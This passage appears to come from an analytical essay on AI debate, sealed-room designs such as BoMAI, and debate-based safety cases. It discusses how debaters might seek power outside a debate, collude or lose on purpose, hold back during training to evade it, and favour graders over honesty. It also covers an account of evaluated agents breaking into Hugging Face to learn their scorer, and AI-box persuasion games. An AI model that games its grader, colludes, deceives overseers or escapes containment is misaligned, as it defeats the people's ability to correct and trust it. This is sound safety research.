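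In one of their examples, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule is free of conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet ten requirements and breaks one, and the organiser checks a requirement chosen at random each time. If the organiser makes no mistakes, the flawed schedule passes 20 checks about 12% of the time and 40 checks about 1.5% of the time. But if the organiser has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound schedule at each check, a sound one passes 20 checks only 67% of the time and 40 checks 45% of the time. More checks therefore make it more likely that the organiser will reject a false claim, but also a true one. Zhang and colleagues show that small checks can still work better than one large check for the same total effort, if they are sufficiently easier to do correctly.

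Assistance games address a different difficulty from debate, which assumes that the judge knows a good answer when its merits are clear. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share one goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has to learn it from what the person says and does. A system unsure whether patients care more about living longer or about avoiding side effects would have a reason to ask, and to accept correction, because it can learn about the goal from the person's answers and corrections.

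Unlike a debate, an assistance game has no opponent and no verdict. It could help a hospital decide what a cancer proposal should aim for, but it would not help staff check whether the proposal meets that aim. The system also needs an accurate account of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. If it assumes that a tired doctor's hurried choices were carefully considered, it will learn the wrong goal.

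### What must hold besides the game

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company, where the main fear is that the system will sabotage research by producing false results. One copy of the system discusses ideas with staff and cannot run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send this second copy a question and let it run for perhaps 12 hours, in which it might do as much work as a person does in one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre.

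The safety case depends on four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
- A system that plays this well gives correct answers almost all the time.
- Its error rate stays low once people are using it.
- The errors that remain cannot add up to unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if the system holds back during training. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument to keep training from reinforcing that way of arguing. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One possible test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against it. If Alice's reward then falls sharply, Bob had better moves that the original training had not brought out. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap.

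For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and asks a human judge about each endpoint. Debate has to reach the same answers as this process, which obfuscated arguments or a lack of stability could prevent. Those answers also have to be correct. An experienced researcher's sense that a project is promising may be sound but impossible to defend step by step. If each judge sees only one endpoint, a false argument might succeed by changing a word's meaning between subclaims. Judges may also share a bias. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors of judgement to average out over training and worry mainly about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues' results suggest that this may be too optimistic for some problems.

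The third claim relies on continued training. While the system is in use, the company would have every answer and action debated and would retrain the system at short intervals, so that training continues to reward it for being truthful. Finished papers would get a stricter check. A version of the system trained as a checker would debate each paper several times, and staff would use the paper only if it passed every time.

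The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions effective sabotage requires. Suppose it takes at least ten, and the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1%. The expected number of bad actions is one, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But deliberate sabotage would not be spread evenly across runs. A system could behave perfectly for 99 runs and make 100 errors in the next without exceeding the same average, so a low average error rate is not enough without frequent retraining during each run.

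Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also applies only where a few mistakes can do little damage, since a single catastrophic action would defeat it however low the error rate was. Their sketch relies heavily on isolation to keep the damage small. The offline data centre limits what the agent can affect during a run, and the resets are meant to stop it from carrying a plan over to the next run.

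## Whether debaters would have reason to seek power outside the debate

Isolation can limit what a system trained by debate affects, but the system might still have reason to go beyond those limits. Debate is meant to make honesty the best way to win, but a debater that is honest only in order to win would have reason to switch methods if it found a more reliable way.

In a 2019 discussion of Michael Cohen's forum post on BoMAI, Wei Dai asked him whether debate was "benign", Cohen's term at the time for a system with no goals in the outside world. Cohen answered "No!" and wrote that either debater would gain by getting the operator to create another AI agent that takes over the world, replaces the operator and settles the debate in that debater's favour.

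Dai then suggested building a room around the debaters and the judge, with a door that ends the episode when it opens, and asked whether that would be enough in practice. Cohen replied that adding two other parts of his own design would more or less give them BoMAI. In *The "AI Debate" Debate* (2020), Cohen called the incentive to seek power outside the debate his main concern about debate. He thought it had little to do with debate's special features and much more to do with the old worry about boxed systems that talk to people.

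### The argument step by step

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating which cancer drug the hospital should test. Cohen's argument then has five premises:

1. Alice makes whatever statements give her the best chance of being recorded as the winner.
2. Events outside the debate can change who is recorded as the winner.
3. Alice's statements can set off such events before the verdict is final, for example by leading the judge to run a program.
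4. This gives her a better chance of winning than arguing about the drug does.
5. Bob does not stop her.

If all five are true, Alice's best move is to seek power outside the debate, even if she has no interest in power for its own sake. The game is zero-sum, so Alice and Bob want opposite verdicts, but this does not restrict how either of them gets one. Two chess players also want opposite results, and either could still win by bribing the arbiter.

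The first premise is about the goals trained systems actually have. It matches how Irving and colleagues define the game, in which each debater maximises its probability of winning, so we can accept it for now.

The next two premises depend partly on time, because an outside event can change the verdict only before it is final. Cohen imagines a chatbot that prints one word at a time and reads what the operator types back. He is fairly sure it will never construct a dangerous argument if it optimizes only for the next reply. But if it plans over a long enough conversation, he thinks it would very likely take over the world to control the replies it receives. He suggests starting with very short debates and lengthening them until they just begin to be useful. He admits this is not very satisfactory, because the length at which debates become dangerous may vary widely between topics. A debate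 about how to stop other people from deploying dangerous AI could be especially risky.

A commenter objected that limiting the number of exchanges does not limit the time they take. If the staff go on holiday for a month before typing the next reply, outside events during that month could affect the reply, even if the system optimizes only for that reply. The holiday may be unlikely, but preparing for it might take the system almost no effort. Cohen answered that a system could not set off such a plan with a single word, and both agreed that a system restricted to one word would be useless. The objection is stronger for longer messages. If the hospital allows six statements and the judge then takes a week to decide, outside events during that week could change the result.

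The third premise is weaker for most training debates, because Irving and colleagues do not expect people to judge them all. A reward predictor, a model trained to imitate human judges, would decide most of them, so there would usually be no person to persuade. Suppose a person judges one debate in 50, the debaters can't tell which, and Alice has a scheme that always works on people and always fails on the predictor. She would win 2% of debates if she always used it, against about 50% if she argued normally. If she could tell when a person was judging, she could use the scheme only in those debates.

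The third premise is stronger in other uses of debate. Irving and colleagues also want to train systems that act, such as robots, by holding a debate about each action. Carrying out the winning action might affect how later debates turn out. In the safety case from Buhl and colleagues, debates also continue while the system is in use, so the system would still have verdicts to win.

### Why a losing debater might gamble

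The fourth premise is that a scheme outside the debate gives a better chance of winning than honest argument. Competition can make this more likely. A system working alone can earn a good reward for good work, but two evenly matched debaters each win only half the time, and during any debate one of them is probably behind.

Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind has reason to start a large, risky fight, because only winning counts. They expect the same in debate and worry that it could encourage lying. The reasoning applies equally to schemes to gain power outside the debate. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If a debater, Alice, has only a 5% chance of winning, her expected score is −0.9. A scheme that wins her the debate 30% of the time and otherwise loses it has an expected score of −0.4, so she should try it.

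One suggested remedy is to let the judge award any score from −1 to 1, with the opponent receiving its negative. If Alice is heading for a narrow defeat worth −0.2, seeking power outside the debate is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 40%. This makes the judge's task harder, and a debater facing a crushing defeat would still have little to lose.

Another participant in the 2019 discussion suggested tilting some debates, such as one about whether to release an AI system, towards the safer option. This would make it harder to win with a bad argument for release. However, the debater arguing for release would also have a smaller chance of winning by ordinary means, and so would have less to lose by seeking power outside the debate.

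### When an opponent helps

The most natural reply to Cohen is that Bob has a reason to expose Alice's scheme, because he loses if it works. Irving and colleagues make this argument about a debater that tries to take control of the judge or the software running the debate. They also describe debates over answers too long for the judge to read, in which the debaters reveal only parts of the answer. Bob could then warn about a dangerous proposal while most of it stayed hidden. In another variant, each debater can see the other's internal computations from earlier turns, which Irving and colleagues expect would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily trivial to refute.

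This reply depends on more than the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If Alice says something false about a drug, the judge can hear Bob's answer before deciding. But an attempt to gain power outside the debate might need to succeed only once, and it might succeed before Bob's turn.

Cohen also doubts that an opponent offers much protection when both debaters are looking for such schemes. He compares them to two equally good basketball players shooting at one hoop from opposite sides, whose balls keep colliding above it. Unless the shot is very difficult, he thinks one of them will probably score. Similarly, he does not expect a judge facing two dangerous debaters to be much less likely to end up trusting one of them than a judge facing a single dangerous system.

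Whether he is right depends on how often each debater blocks the other. Suppose one system alone has a 10% chance of success. In the table, both debaters make an attempt, each with the same 10% chance unless the other blocks it, and the attempts are independent.

| Share of attempts the opponent blocks | Chance that at least one debater succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 2.0% |

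If the debaters block fewer than about half of each other's attempts, the hospital would be safer with one system than with two. Irving and colleagues in effect hope for something like the bottom row. Measuring the actual blocking rate for a very capable system would require letting it make such attempts.

### When an opponent does not help

Irving and colleagues describe a case in which one debater, Alice, interferes with the software so that the game stops being zero-sum and "both Alice and Bob win forever". Bob, the other debater, has no reason to expose the scheme because he benefits from it too.

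Suppose each win is worth 1 and Bob counts his reward over 100 debates. If he exposes the scheme, he wins this debate and can expect to win about half of the remaining 99, for a total of 50.5. If he goes along with it and it succeeds, he receives 100. If failure leaves him with nothing, he should go along whenever the chance of success is above 50.5%. If he counts only the current debate, exposing the scheme earns him the maximum of 1, so he has no reason to help. Bob is therefore a much more reliable guard if he is myopic.

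Irving and colleagues argue that remembering past debates should not change how the debaters play, because treating each zero-sum game separately is at least as good as any other strategy. Their argument depends on every later game staying zero-sum, which this scheme would change.

Developers could also accidentally give the debaters a shared interest. Suppose Bob notices a dangerous flaw in Alice's proposal that is hard to explain. If he stays quiet, he has a 40% chance of winning. If he raises it, he wins 36% of the time, Alice wins 44%, and the judge is confused the other 20%. If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win to each debater, raising the flaw is worth 0.46 of a win to Bob, so he speaks up. If, to encourage clear arguments, the developers instead make both debaters lose when the judge is confused, raising the flaw is worth only 0.36, so he keeps quiet and the danger stays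 hidden.

Even debaters with strictly opposed rewards may cooperate if they disagree about the facts. If Alice and Bob each expect to win the debate through the same scheme, both will support it. Copies of the same system should rarely disagree in this way, which is one advantage of training debaters against themselves.

Debaters might also share a goal that matters more to them than winning. BlueDot's introductory article *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* gives the example of two models debating whether a lab should deploy them. If both want to be deployed, the one arguing against deployment could lose on purpose.

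Irving and colleagues are uneasy about relying on one debater to expose the other's schemes outside the debate. Debate would be safer if the debaters stayed honest throughout training and if it could also correct a sudden, large departure from honesty. If it is safe only because the debaters have always been honest, that safety is probably unstable, since a debater gets no practice at exposing outside schemes if its opponent never tries one. Developers might notice an attack that debaters learn gradually, because one side would start winning unusually often, but they would get no such warning if the first successful attack let the system escape.

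### Whether a strong enough opponent would be sufficient

Replying to Cohen in the discussion of *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Paul Christiano argued that debate is unlikely to be safe unless it is also competitive, meaning that its honest debaters are about as capable as a malicious system would be. Honest debaters that capable can help people notice and stop a malicious one, while weaker ones leave people to supervise a system much smarter than they are with little help. Christiano thought it would be much harder to keep every harmful tendency out of a system than to make sure that harmful tendencies never gain an advantage.

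He also doubted that Cohen's scenario would arise on its own. If a lab's AI could easily kill people to win a debate, he wrote, someone else's AI had probably already killed them for their money. Cohen objected that this argument would leave little hope for any safety work as AI improved. He expected one or two leading projects to be months, perhaps more than a year, ahead of the rest. In that time, a lab might be able to control its own system under careful conditions but not under careless ones.

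Cohen suggested distinguishing two faults that the word "misaligned" covers, ambition (trying to take over the world) and deceit (trying to mislead the judge). The two may need different solutions. Christiano hopes a strong opponent can deal with both. Cohen would use an isolated room to deal with ambition, then let researchers work on deceit by trial and error.

Cohen's approach seems safer to start with because it doesn't need the honest debater to keep up at every stage of training. But Christiano has a point about usefulness. A sealed room can keep one lab's debaters from wanting to take over, but it can't protect anyone from other people's systems unless the debaters also produce good answers.

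### Debate inside a sealed room

In a boxed debate, the judge sits in the room with the computer that runs the debaters, and the debate ends before the door opens. The verdict is final by the time the judge can run a program outside, so an outside agent could not help Alice win. Cohen describes an ordinary AI box as having "a giant hole in it", because the person who reads the output can act on it straight away. With the judge inside too, developers no longer have to guess how long a debate can safely last.

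As with BoMAI, this works only if each debater counts reward from the current debate alone.

The hospital would also have to decide what happens if the judge leaves early. BoMAI receives 0 for the remaining steps, but this rule works less well with two debaters. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and both debaters get 0 when the judge leaves, a losing debater would lose nothing by driving the judge out. If each gets half a win instead, a losing debater gains by frightening the judge into leaving. A third option is to make the judge record which side is ahead before the door unlocks, so that every debate has a winner chosen on the arguments heard so far.

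This third rule would also help with the medical emergency. BoMAI has reason to tell a sick operator to stay. In a boxed debate, the debater that is ahead benefits if the judge leaves at once, so it has reason to say that the symptoms are serious. It would have the same reason if the judge were well, but the other debater would then have reason to disagree, so the judge would at least hear both views.

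The safety case for debate covers only settings where no single error does much harm. Buhl and colleagues list high-stakes settings as an open problem, because a system's good behaviour must carry over more reliably there to situations it did not meet in training. A room that removed the motive for a takeover would bring the hospital closer to the settings the safety case covers, which gives some indirect support for combining debate with isolation.

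### Criticism in later episodes

Cohen and colleagues, who designed BoMAI, had already borrowed from debate while using only one system. They imagine that BoMAI presents a convincing proposal that later turns out to be wrong. A team of operators, who now understand the problem better, enters the room to hear a new proposal. In the next episode, they ask BoMAI for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. If BoMAI persuades them, they go back for another proposal, better prepared to judge it.

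BoMAI can both make a proposal and later attack it because it is myopic. A system that cared about its whole history might defend its earlier proposal to protect its reputation. BoMAI gains nothing from defending work it has already been rewarded for, so it will attack that work as readily as anyone else's. Between episodes, the operators can also run experiments and learn from the results.

Dai pointed out that a single round of criticism doesn't settle anything, because BoMAI also chooses its criticism to sound convincing. The operators would have to search the tree of arguments by hand, using another episode to hear the case against the criticism, then another for the case against that. Whenever they found that an answer was bad, they would have to ask for a replacement and start again.

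If the operators hear three responses to every statement and follow the tree six levels deep, they have to hear 1,093 statements, counting the original proposal. At one episode a day, this takes three years. Two debaters follow one path through the same tree, so the judge hears seven statements. Debate therefore contributes to the sealed room mainly by having the AI systems look for the important objections, so the operators don't have to try them all.

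Cohen accepted that the search would grow exponentially, but hoped that operators would learn to recognise bad reasoning. BoMAI might then learn that reasoning correctly was a good way to be convincing. Dai thought BoMAI could instead work through the many bad arguments that people find persuasive, and saw no way to tell which would happen without a superintelligent AI to test.

### Evidence the judge cannot fetch

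The sealed room also makes some debates harder to settle. Irving and colleagues note that a debate works only if the debaters can't fake the evidence they show the judge. Debating whether a hidden coin landed heads is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin. If the debate were about whether tumours absorb a drug, a judge in an open debate could telephone the laboratory and ask for the tissue samples, while a judge in a sealed room would have only the evidence the hospital had chosen to bring.

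The hospital can't let the judge wait for the laboratory's results, because the debaters would then have a reason to influence the laboratory. It could instead end the debate, collect the missing samples and hold a new debate the next day. This takes longer, but myopic debaters have no reason to influence what happens between debates.

### What a proof would still need

When Dai proposed the room in 2019, Cohen thought it might be enough to make debate benign, but he didn't know how to prove this without adding an amnesia chamber. In the first version of BoMAI, the operator left through an antechamber where, with a fixed probability, they had to take a drug that erased all memory of the episode.

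The drug was meant to expose harmful world-models, which predict that events outside can change the reward. Such a model has to compute those events without information on whether the operator will remember anything, and each wrong guess wastes computing time. If the operator takes the drug half the time and each wrong guess wastes 1,000 steps, the harmful model wastes an average of 500 steps per episode. The first version of BoMAI penalised slow models, so a large enough penalty would eventually rule it out. Cohen and colleagues later penalised memory use instead and no longer needed the chamber.

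Cohen also wanted an explorer, his term at the time for the mentor. He doubted that anyone could prove much about how useful the debaters would be without one. In a debate, the explorer would presumably argue one side.

Adding a second debater creates a further problem. Cohen first proposed putting two copies of BoMAI, Alice and Bob, in the room and giving Bob a reward of one minus Alice's. Dai objected that each would have to simulate the other, which is impossible because Alice's model of the room would have to include Bob, whose model would include Alice, and so on without end.

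Cohen agreed and withdrew the idea. He offered a rough alternative in which each debater treats the room as responding to a pair of statements, its own and its opponent's, and plans as if the opponent will always make the most damaging reply. Dai thought this should work, but added that it was hard to predict how superintelligent debaters would behave in front of a human judge. The published theorem does not automatically cover this arrangement, because it assumes that the true environment is among the models the system considers, and each debater's environment now includes the other debater.

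### Four arrangements compared

The table compares boxed debate with the two schemes it combines and with an ordinary isolated oracle, which is air-gapped and counts reward over its whole lifetime. "Open debate" means debate without isolation.

| Arrangement | Reach | Motive for outside power | Correctness of answers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Anything the judge or a connected computer can do, during the debate or afterwards | Present if an outside scheme could change the verdict and the opponent would not stop it | Rewarded if refuting a lie is easier than telling one | An equally capable opponent exposes dangerous schemes as well as false claims |
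| Isolated oracle | What readers do with its answers, if the barrier holds | Present, because outside power could raise its later rewards | Rewarded only as far as readers can check the answers | The barrier holds and the answers are too limited to do serious harm |
| BoMAI | What the operator does after the episode | None in the limit, under the theorem's assumptions | Rewarded only as far as the operator can recognise it, though criticism in later episodes may help | Nothing leaves the room early, and the system learns that outside events cannot affect its current reward |
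| Boxed debate | What the judge does after the debate | Probably none, but the BoMAI theorem does not cover two debaters | Rewarded as in open debate, but only on evidence already in the room | BoMAI's assumptions still hold with a second system present, and refuting a lie is easier than telling one |

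## Whether trained systems want what these arguments assume

The arguments for the sealed room and for debate both assume a system that tries to maximise its reward in the current episode. Cohen and colleagues could build this goal into BoMAI because it is an algorithm that calculates the expected reward of each plan and picks the best. In practice, a hospital would use a neural network, and nobody writes a goal into one. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and several different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

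### Reward and learned goals

A simple form of reinforcement learning changes the network after each action according to the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $G$ is the total reward that followed the action. A large $G$ makes the action more likely next time. The reward is a number in the training program that controls how much the network changes. The network can improve under this rule without representing that number, let alone wanting it to be high.

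A network can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game, although its developers had rewarded it for collecting a coin. Another program seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

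Suppose the hospital trains a system in 10-step episodes and its cancer proposals score well. The system may have learned to care about good proposals, about the operator's approval, or about some project of its own that high scores help to protect. It may also have learned a collection of habits with no overall aim. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes finer distinctions. For example, it distinguishes systems that seek reward for the whole episode from those that care only about the reward that follows the present action. It predicts that real systems will have blurred mixtures of such motives.

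### What other goals do to each argument

In the earlier example, a plan that made the operator leave early lost BoMAI 3.6 units of reward. A system that wants something outside the room may accept that loss. If it values the outcome as much as 100 units of reward, a 4% chance of success is worth 4 units, which is more than it would lose. It may not have to lose any reward, because the operator will leave with the finished proposal anyway, and the system can write the proposal to suit its own ends.

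| What the system has learned to pursue | In a sealed room with short episodes | In a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | Has no reason to seek outside power | Is honest if honesty is the best way to win |
| Reward over many episodes | Can use outside power to raise its later rewards | May help its opponent if both can then win future debates |
| An outcome in the outside world | Can use its proposal to bring the outcome about | May lose on purpose, or cooperate with an opponent that wants the same outcome |
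| Nothing in particular (it has habits that scored well) | Makes no plans for outside power, but may act unpredictably in unfamiliar situations | Argues as it did in training, honestly or not |

Goals outside the debate are a particular problem for this scheme because the debaters are usually copies of one network, so a goal that one has learned is probably shared by the other. If both want a certain company's drug to succeed, the judge no longer has an honest critic to rely on.

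Limits on reach work the same way in every row. A list of pre-approved answers, for example, is as safe as its worst entry, whatever the system wants. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes a similar distinction between controlling an AI system's motivations and controlling its options. The sealed room does both, so even if it fails to shape the system's motives, its walls still stop the system from acting outside during the episode. But the hospital then has to worry about everything the operator carries out of the room, which the incentive argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

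### The reply from myopic training

A defender of the sealed room can answer that training on short episodes at least doesn't encourage longer-term plans. If training counted reward over many episodes, it would reinforce a takeover that produced more reward than honest work. When training counts only the current episode, a takeover that succeeds next month adds no reward, and preparing for it uses up steps that could have produced some. A system that spends one of its ten steps on such preparation might get a reward of 5.4 instead of 6, and training would gradually remove the habit.

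This is an advantage, but only against plans that reduce reward during training. A system with a long-term aim could work honestly for all ten steps, earn the full 6, and wait. It might do this because it expects training to change its aim if it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, as opposed to terminal reward-seeking, in which a system wants approval for its own sake. Both kinds of system earn the same 6 as one that wants to help, so the update rule treats all three the same. More varied training episodes do not solve the problem if the system correctly anticipates what earns reward in each.

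Waiting of this kind requires a system to think about what training will do to it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally does this. In records of standard tests, it reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, though nobody had prompted it to and the tests did not mention training. The model appeared to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended, so these examples are not evidence of a hidden hostile aim. They do show that a trained model can take account of effects beyond the current episode, which a strictly myopic system would ignore.

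Reinforcement learning is also only one stage of training. Developers usually first train a network to imitate example answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, has no rewards and no episodes to shorten. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traces many of the safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning. One trait, a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test, came largely from the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the tendency, but replacing the answers with a different model's did. A hospital that bought such a model and then trained it in ten-step episodes would be adding a short horizon to a system that already had tendencies from earlier training.

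### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A system that wants what its developers intend and a system that wants a high score behave identically as long as the developers reward what they intend. Telling them apart requires separating what is rewarded from what is intended. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did this by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

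They could not just describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised this as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. If $R$ is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the result is

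$$R(\text{grader double, leadership single}) - R(\text{grader single, leadership double}).$$

A positive figure means that the model sides with the grader. The two authorities must disagree because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing, and comply to be helpful.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

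They then tested four snapshots from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whether against users, leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little across snapshots. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

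Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish its task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
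| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The 87% was close to the late snapshot's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The 9% shows how much its honesty depended on what it thought a grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

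Training that rewards cheating strengthens the effect. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tests by altering them. On a choice between two ways of writing code, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15.

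These results support part of what Cohen and colleagues assume, since enough reinforcement learning seems to push models towards caring about their score. They also make Cohen's objection to debate more plausible. A debater that resembled the late o3 snapshot would be honest when it expected honesty to win, and probably not otherwise. But the method does not distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, and the sealed room works only against terminal reward-seeking. The method also does not measure whether a model cares more about this episode's score than the next one's.

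The trend also comes from a single training run, measured mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how a particular model was trained, and a hospital could not assume that its own system had either the dangerous or the convenient form.

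### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Whether a model learns habits or pursues its score may depend on how varied its training is. If it trains for 1,000 episodes on a single kind of task, a habit suited to that task can be useful in all of them. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit is useful in only ten, while working out what the grader rewards is useful in every one. Training can then favour this general strategy even if the model rarely used it at the start.

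*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, however rare it is at first. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so if reward-seeking starts out rarer by a given factor, multiplying the variety by another fixed factor can offset this.

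Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It tests the resulting account on real models. Most arguments about how training changes a model have so far been qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers a common way to test them.

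If varied training does favour reward-seeking, the general-purpose systems that a hospital would most like to use are also the most likely to pursue high scores. Debate could strengthen this tendency. Developers would train debaters on questions from many subjects but use the same kind of judge for all of them, so learning what persuades the judge would help debaters win in every subject.

*RL creates split personas* suggests a rival account, in which training gives a model different characters for different contexts instead of one general wish to please graders. This fits cases where a model misbehaves only when a particular cue is present, though the essay concedes that the account does not really explain why models talk more about graders as training goes on. For the hospital, split personas would make good behaviour in the sealed room weak evidence about behaviour anywhere else.

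Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seeking systems are notably safer than ones that scheme for control of the world's resources, because separate copies generally have no common goal and many would settle for something easy to provide. It also warns that vastly superhuman versions would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

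The most detailed evidence about motives outside the laboratory comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated, about 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

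OpenAI had at first given a slightly different motive. It said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that they were mostly trying to understand the scorer. On either account, they wanted something outside their environment because it could help them pass. Many of those that first looked for a way to cheat had accidentally received impossible tasks, so honest work would have gained them nothing. A debater who is certain to lose is in the same position, because almost any gamble would improve its prospects.

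The case can be read as support for the theory behind the sealed room. On this reading, reward-seeking agents go outside when something there could help their score, and the room is designed to remove that condition. The agents in this case had days to act, and outside information could still affect their result. In Cohen's design, the score is final before anything outside can influence it, so breaking into another company's computers would not have raised their score.

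Even on this reading, the room offers less protection when a task is impossible. The door keeps BoMAI at its task only while BoMAI has reward to lose, and an impossible task offers none. BoMAI would still gain nothing from outside power, but sending the operator out with a harmful answer would not reduce its reward. A hospital using such a room would want to give some reward for an honest report that a task cannot be done.

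METR's finding about the agents' motives is less certain than its count of the agents. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigators also relied heavily on what the attacking agents wrote to themselves and to each other. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning often does not match its final action, so they prefer to change a model's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Nobody has reported such a test on the agents involved in the attack.

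One of METR's observations fits the interpretation less well. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the group. This could still be self-interested if they expected to fail anyway and hoped the group would find a method in time to help them. It would count against the interpretation if agents had given up a pass they could have had so that others might succeed, or had continued the attack once their own scores were final, because a system that cares only about its current reward has no reason to do either.

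Researchers could test the interpretation more directly by placing the same agents in two simulated environments that differ only in whether anything outside can affect the score. If far fewer agents tried to get out when nothing outside could affect it, that would support the idea behind the sealed room. If about as many tried in both, the agents would have some other reason to leave, and fixing the score before the door opens would not remove that reason.

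## Whether the person reading the output can be protected

Even an unambitious system has an incentive to influence the person who scores it, and every useful design lets it communicate with that person. The system can use this communication to inform the person or to engage in judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right.

Isolation protects the reader only by restricting what the system can send, and nothing challenges the output that gets through. Debate adds an opposing system to challenge it. The judge may then read more text, all of it from systems trained to win, and relies on each system to expose the other's misleading claims.

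### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence that a narrow channel may not be enough comes from Yudkowsky's role-plays as a confined AI, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. Each gatekeeper only had to refuse to release him. Yudkowsky would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for refusing, but both released him.

After the second game he wrote down rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours but may resist in any way, including by being illogical. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.

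Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger stakes. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. According to LessWrong, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, by contrast, had approached Yudkowsky.

The rules also forbid both players from revealing anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that anyone who read how a gatekeeper gave in could say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and go on feeling safe. Because of this secrecy, nobody else can tell whether what persuaded the gatekeepers would also work on a trained operator.

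Three wins in five games give a very poor estimate of how often such persuasion works. Even with a random sample of gatekeepers, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and these gatekeepers were not a random sample. The stakes may have mattered too. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later said he had intended to be indifferent to the money and curious about the method. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside reason to win. A hospital's operator would have a much better reason than money to hold out.

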